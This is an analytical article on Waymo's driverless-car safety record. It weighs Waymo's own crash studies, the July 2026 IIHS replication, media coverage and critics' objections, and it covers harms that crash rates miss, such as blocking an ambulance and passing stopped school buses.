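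| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Fatal injury | at least 2 | 6 | not established |

Even with only three events, the plausible reduction in serious or fatal crashes ranges from about 85% to 99%. Only about one in ten of the 58 expected crashes would be fatal, so the 95% figure overwhelmingly reflects serious injuries that people survive and doesn't show that deaths fell by that much. Waymo's three serious or fatal crashes probably include the two deaths of 2025.

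The reduction varies by city and type of crash. For crashes with any reported injury, it is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. IIHS, using a different method on about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

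Waymo's cars also do four times as large a share of their driving overnight as people do, and the human crash rate between midnight and 4 a.m. is at least double its average. The benchmark on the data site adjusts for where in a city the cars drive but not for when, which probably makes the comparison harder on Waymo. In a separate study of 127 million miles, Waymo's researchers matched both time and place and estimated 359 fewer injury crashes, 53% of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. So a good part of the benefit comes from replacing people at the hours when they are most often tired or drunk, and a sober commuter at noon would benefit less.

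In 2023, Carol Flannagan thought Waymo's mileage was too small to call its cars safer. In a statement that Waymo published in June 2026, she said the company was now "driving enough miles to make direct comparisons to human drivers on crash rates" and that the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions. Her change of position vindicates Victor on injuries, though it came about 18 months after his claim. Her statement concerns crash rates in general and does not mention deaths.

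All these figures cover surface streets. Waymo says it has driven only limited miles on freeways and will report on them separately when it has enough. That could take a while, because human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways, so Waymo would need more miles there to show that its rate is lower.

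## How reporters and outside researchers treated Waymo's own studies

Most reporters made clear that the safety figures came from Waymo, but few mentioned that Victor had co-written the studies he was explaining. In December 2023, Hawkins told readers that Kristofer Kusano and John Scanlon had co-written the 7.1-million-mile study, but gave only a job title for Victor, who was also an author. A year later, NBC Bay Area quoted Victor and Tilia Gode on the insurance study without saying that both had helped write it.

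The omission is fairly minor, because anyone who knows that Victor works for Waymo knows that he has an interest in the result. But it does affect how to read some of his remarks, since he was praising his own work when he told NBC about "the scientific rigor behind our data."

### Headlines and wording

The Verge's *Waymo Is Using Insurance Data About Self-Driving Cars* (2023) said the company was using the data "to make the case" that its cars are safer, a phrase that presents the claim as one side's argument. NBC used the verb "tout," which suggests salesmanship, and asked in its headline, "but are they safer than humans?" It had asked nearly the same question about the 7.1-million-mile study. The question was more reasonable in 2023 than in December 2024, when the evidence on injuries was much stronger, but it was still fair to ask about deaths.

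Other outlets repeated the claim as fact. Electrek (2024) called the cars' safety performance "undeniably better" than that of the most high-tech cars people drive today, the same overstatement as in Waymo's own headline. A year earlier, Electrek had advised taking Waymo's data "with a grain of salt" because companies have an obvious incentive to flatter themselves. The later study was larger, but Waymo had the same incentive. Futurism's headline for Tangermann's article, *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It's Almost Comical*, didn't identify Waymo as the source of the data, which readers learned only from the article itself. InsideEVs was more careful with the 56.7-million-mile study, attributing it to Waymo at the start and warning of "some drawbacks."

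### Who was behind the insurance study

Reporters disagreed about Waymo's role in the December 2024 insurance study. Fortune's *Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%* (Rogelberg, 2025) described it as a Swiss Re study "commissioned by Waymo," while Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* called it "a non-paid partnership."

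The paper's disclosure cites the research collaboration that the two companies announced in September 2022. Waymo (2022) described the collaboration as joint work on assessing the risks of automated vehicles and did not mention a fee. Engadget's description is therefore more accurate, although the announcement does not rule out payment.

At least three of the 2024 study's six authors, Gode, Scanlon and Victor, worked for Waymo. Both Fortune's wording and Waymo's own title, "New Swiss Re study," make the work sound more independent of Waymo than it was. Similarly, Waymo (2023) described the first insurance study as "led by Swiss Re," and KTVU's *Waymo says its driverless cars safer than those driven by humans* repeated the description. Understanding AI told readers that Waymo had co-authored the 2024 study. It also explained that the results were still credible because people outside Waymo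 decide whether to file a claim and claims adjusters decide who was responsible.

Swiss Re hoped to insure autonomous vehicles, and one of its executives said in 2022 that the partnership would help with "enabling insurance of autonomous vehicles." The company therefore had a reason to welcome favorable results, but it also had a reason to want accurate ones, since an insurer that underestimates claims loses money.

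### Reviewers, journals and public records

Waymo's announcement of its December 2023 study quoted David Zuby, chief research officer of IIHS, who had reviewed the papers. Zuby called them "a good-faith effort" and the results "encouraging." Hawkins printed the same quotation without mentioning that it appeared in Waymo's announcement. An expert who reads a paper in this way can spot a bad method or an exaggerated conclusion but does not normally check the underlying data, so Zuby's comment is good evidence that the method was reasonable and weak evidence that the numbers were right. The company also chooses whom to ask and which comments to publish.

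In journal peer review, the company doesn't choose who reviews its paper. Reviewers can demand changes, but they rarely recount the crashes and cannot check the mileage. Peer review also came after the publicity here. Kusano and colleagues posted their paper in December 2023 and last revised it in October 2024, by which time the 85% reduction in the headlines had become 80%. Slashdot's *In Contrast To Cruise, Waymo Is Touting Its Vehicles' Safety* called the study "peer-reviewed" when Waymo had only submitted it to a journal.

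Outsiders can use public crash reports to look for crashes that Waymo left out or classified too favorably, but Waymo writes those reports, which weakens the check. Shladover and a co-author used them to calculate their own crash rates, and Understanding AI read the reports of 38 serious crashes. Only one of those crashes was clearly Waymo's fault. In that crash, a Waymo car in Los Angeles pushed a plastic crate into the path of a scooter, and the rider fell.

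In a February 2026 letter to a Senate committee, the lobbying group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety used the same records to criticize Waymo, writing that about 80% of its crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally. Those percentages are shares of all crashes, so they don't show how often rear-end crashes happen. By Waymo's figures, its cars have fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

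### The IIHS study of July 2026

In 2024, Hawkins wrote that Waymo could not win mainstream acceptance unless independent groups verified and replicated its data. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far. After the sorting described earlier, they had 64 reportable crashes of driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles between July 2021 and December 2024. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on how to classify each crash, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

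Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes. The expected numbers in this table are each city's human rate multiplied by Waymo's mileage there.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% lower |
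| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 192 | 67% lower |

The total here is 67% instead of 68% because the researchers pooled all human driving in the four areas, which gives Los Angeles far more weight than it had in Waymo's mileage. Weighting by Waymo's miles lowers the injury reduction from 81% to 79%.

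The Austin result means very little, because with one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher.

The 35% figure for San Francisco compares Waymo cars that drove roughly within the city with a human benchmark for a much larger urban area that includes Oakland. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate for that area at 1.27 crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's December 2023 study gave a police-reported rate of 3.79 for San Francisco alone. In Phoenix, the two studies' rates are nearly the same (1.33 and 1.29). The wide boundary therefore probably makes Waymo's advantage in San Francisco look smaller than it is.

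The main uncertainty is the researchers' judgment about which crashes a person would report. Of the 64 crashes they counted, they marked 39 only as "maybe." Leaving those out would raise the overall reduction to 87%. The whole advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly rejected about 128 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor to report, which seems very unlikely.

The researchers also argue that their count was conservative, because police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they had coded as clearly reportable. But applying their own percentages to all 736 crashes gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, which suggests the count was not conservative. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, the total would be about 83 crashes instead of 64, which is still 57% below the human rate.

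Some of the narrower results are weak. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often, but this figure is based on two crashes. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, about as many as human drivers would have had, so the study provides no evidence of a benefit for cyclists.

Waymo told Streetsblog SF that the research "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses" (*Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, 2026). Waymo and IIHS used different methods, so it is reassuring that they found nearly the same percentage reduction in injury crashes. Over about 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo counted 36 injury crashes against an expected 190, a reduction of 81%. For the same two cities and nearly the same miles, IIHS counted 12 against about 58, a reduction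 of 79%. The counts differ because Waymo included every reported injury and used the underreporting adjustment. IIHS did not adjust the police figures, and it excluded many minor injuries, such as when a person complained of pain but left the scene.

IIHS found a 68% reduction in police-reported crashes, compared with 55% in the peer-reviewed version of Waymo's December 2023 study. The periods and benchmarks differ, but part of the gap may be because people call the police about a driverless car after a bump they would otherwise ignore. Waymo counted such crashes, and IIHS tried to remove them.

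The study supports Victor's 2023 claim that the cars were safer than human drivers "in the areas we operate," at least for injury crashes and those serious enough to report. It did not test the insurance results, and it covered too few miles to show an effect on deaths.

IIHS ran the study without Waymo, but the mileage and crash descriptions came from the company. Teoh and a second author, David Kidd, had also written a checklist for such studies with Victor, Kusano and Scanlon. The two groups could therefore overlook the same problems, though sharing a view of good method is no reason to distrust the result.

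The researchers were much more critical of the federal data. Companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description in the regulator's database, and all of a few. The injury categories do not match those in police data, and the records do not show whether a remote worker was steering a car or only advising it. Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. They also call their own method "unsustainable," because nobody can keep reading every report as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's announcement that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the present system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

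### Zipper's case for doubt

Six months before the IIHS study, Zipper (2026), a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argued against celebrating early in a Bloomberg article, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. He had spoken to several researchers who thought the evidence was inadequate. Henry Liu, head of the University of Michigan's transportation technology center, said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and objected that Waymo controls what it releases. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes. The IIHS study has since answered much of Liu's objection, but not the part about mileage.

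Liu also thought it unfair to compare human drivers with cars that mostly use streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The IIHS figures show this mismatch, with nearly half of Waymo's crashes on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, even with freeways excluded. The mismatch could favor either side, because crashes on fast roads are more severe, but slow city streets have more junctions and more people to hit.

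Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that a safety claim is incomplete without information on the remote workers who help the cars. Waymo replied that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found that the company's remote assistance followed industry best practice. The crash rate is a fair measure of the whole service, including those workers. But that rate might not hold if Waymo had fewer remote workers per car as its fleet grew, and an audit of current practice can't show whether it would.

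Philip Koopman objected that a software update could make the cars worse overnight, so companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes. Victor answered that every major update "undergoes rigorous testing and readiness review." Restarting the count after each update would make it nearly impossible to learn anything from the record. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Koopman is still right that good past results don't rule out a bad update.

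Koopman also noted that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without a passenger. When Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety made the same complaint, Waymo replied that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the car. A better answer is that the 68% reduction covers crashes with and without injuries, so empty seats can explain little of it.

Victor told Zipper that there was "not yet sufficient mileage" for statistical conclusions about deaths, a plainer concession than his answer to NBC a year earlier. In the same article, he said Waymo had achieved "more than a ten-fold reduction" in crashes with serious injuries or worse. This matches the company's published reductions of 91% to 92%, which mostly reflect nonfatal injuries.

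Zipper concluded that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash. That was fair for Waymo's competitors, which publish too little data to judge. His conclusion was too skeptical for Waymo on city streets even in January, and the IIHS study has made it harder to defend.

### Harms that crash rates do not count

Zipper also argued that automated cars could cause more crashes by increasing driving, even if the safety data are right. If they were 20% safer per mile but led to 30% more driving, crashes would rise by 4%. With the 68% reduction that IIHS found, total driving would have to more than triple before crashes increased. The argument is stronger for people who switch from trains or buses. Both are much safer than cars, so switching adds risk even if the car is very safe.

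There is some evidence of added traffic. Streetsblog SF cites a July 2026 report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose 2.6% between 2023 and 2025, but the counts it gives, 2,896 and 2,907, differ by only 0.4%. Waymo accounted for roughly 0.1% of surface-street driving in the San Francisco area in 2024, so any effect it had, good or bad, would have been too small to see in citywide totals. Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, told Streetsblog that the company wants to draw people out of their own cars, but offered no evidence that it was doing so.

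Crash rates also miss dangerous or disruptive behavior that does not end in a collision. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, and any harm to a patient would not count as a Waymo crash. The cars have also driven past stopped school buses. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to fix this, but more incidents followed, and the company refused to stop operating around schools. In San Francisco, the cars often pull into bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. The head of the city's bicycle coalition says Waymo told advocates that expecting otherwise was "too high a bar," because customers expect to get out there.
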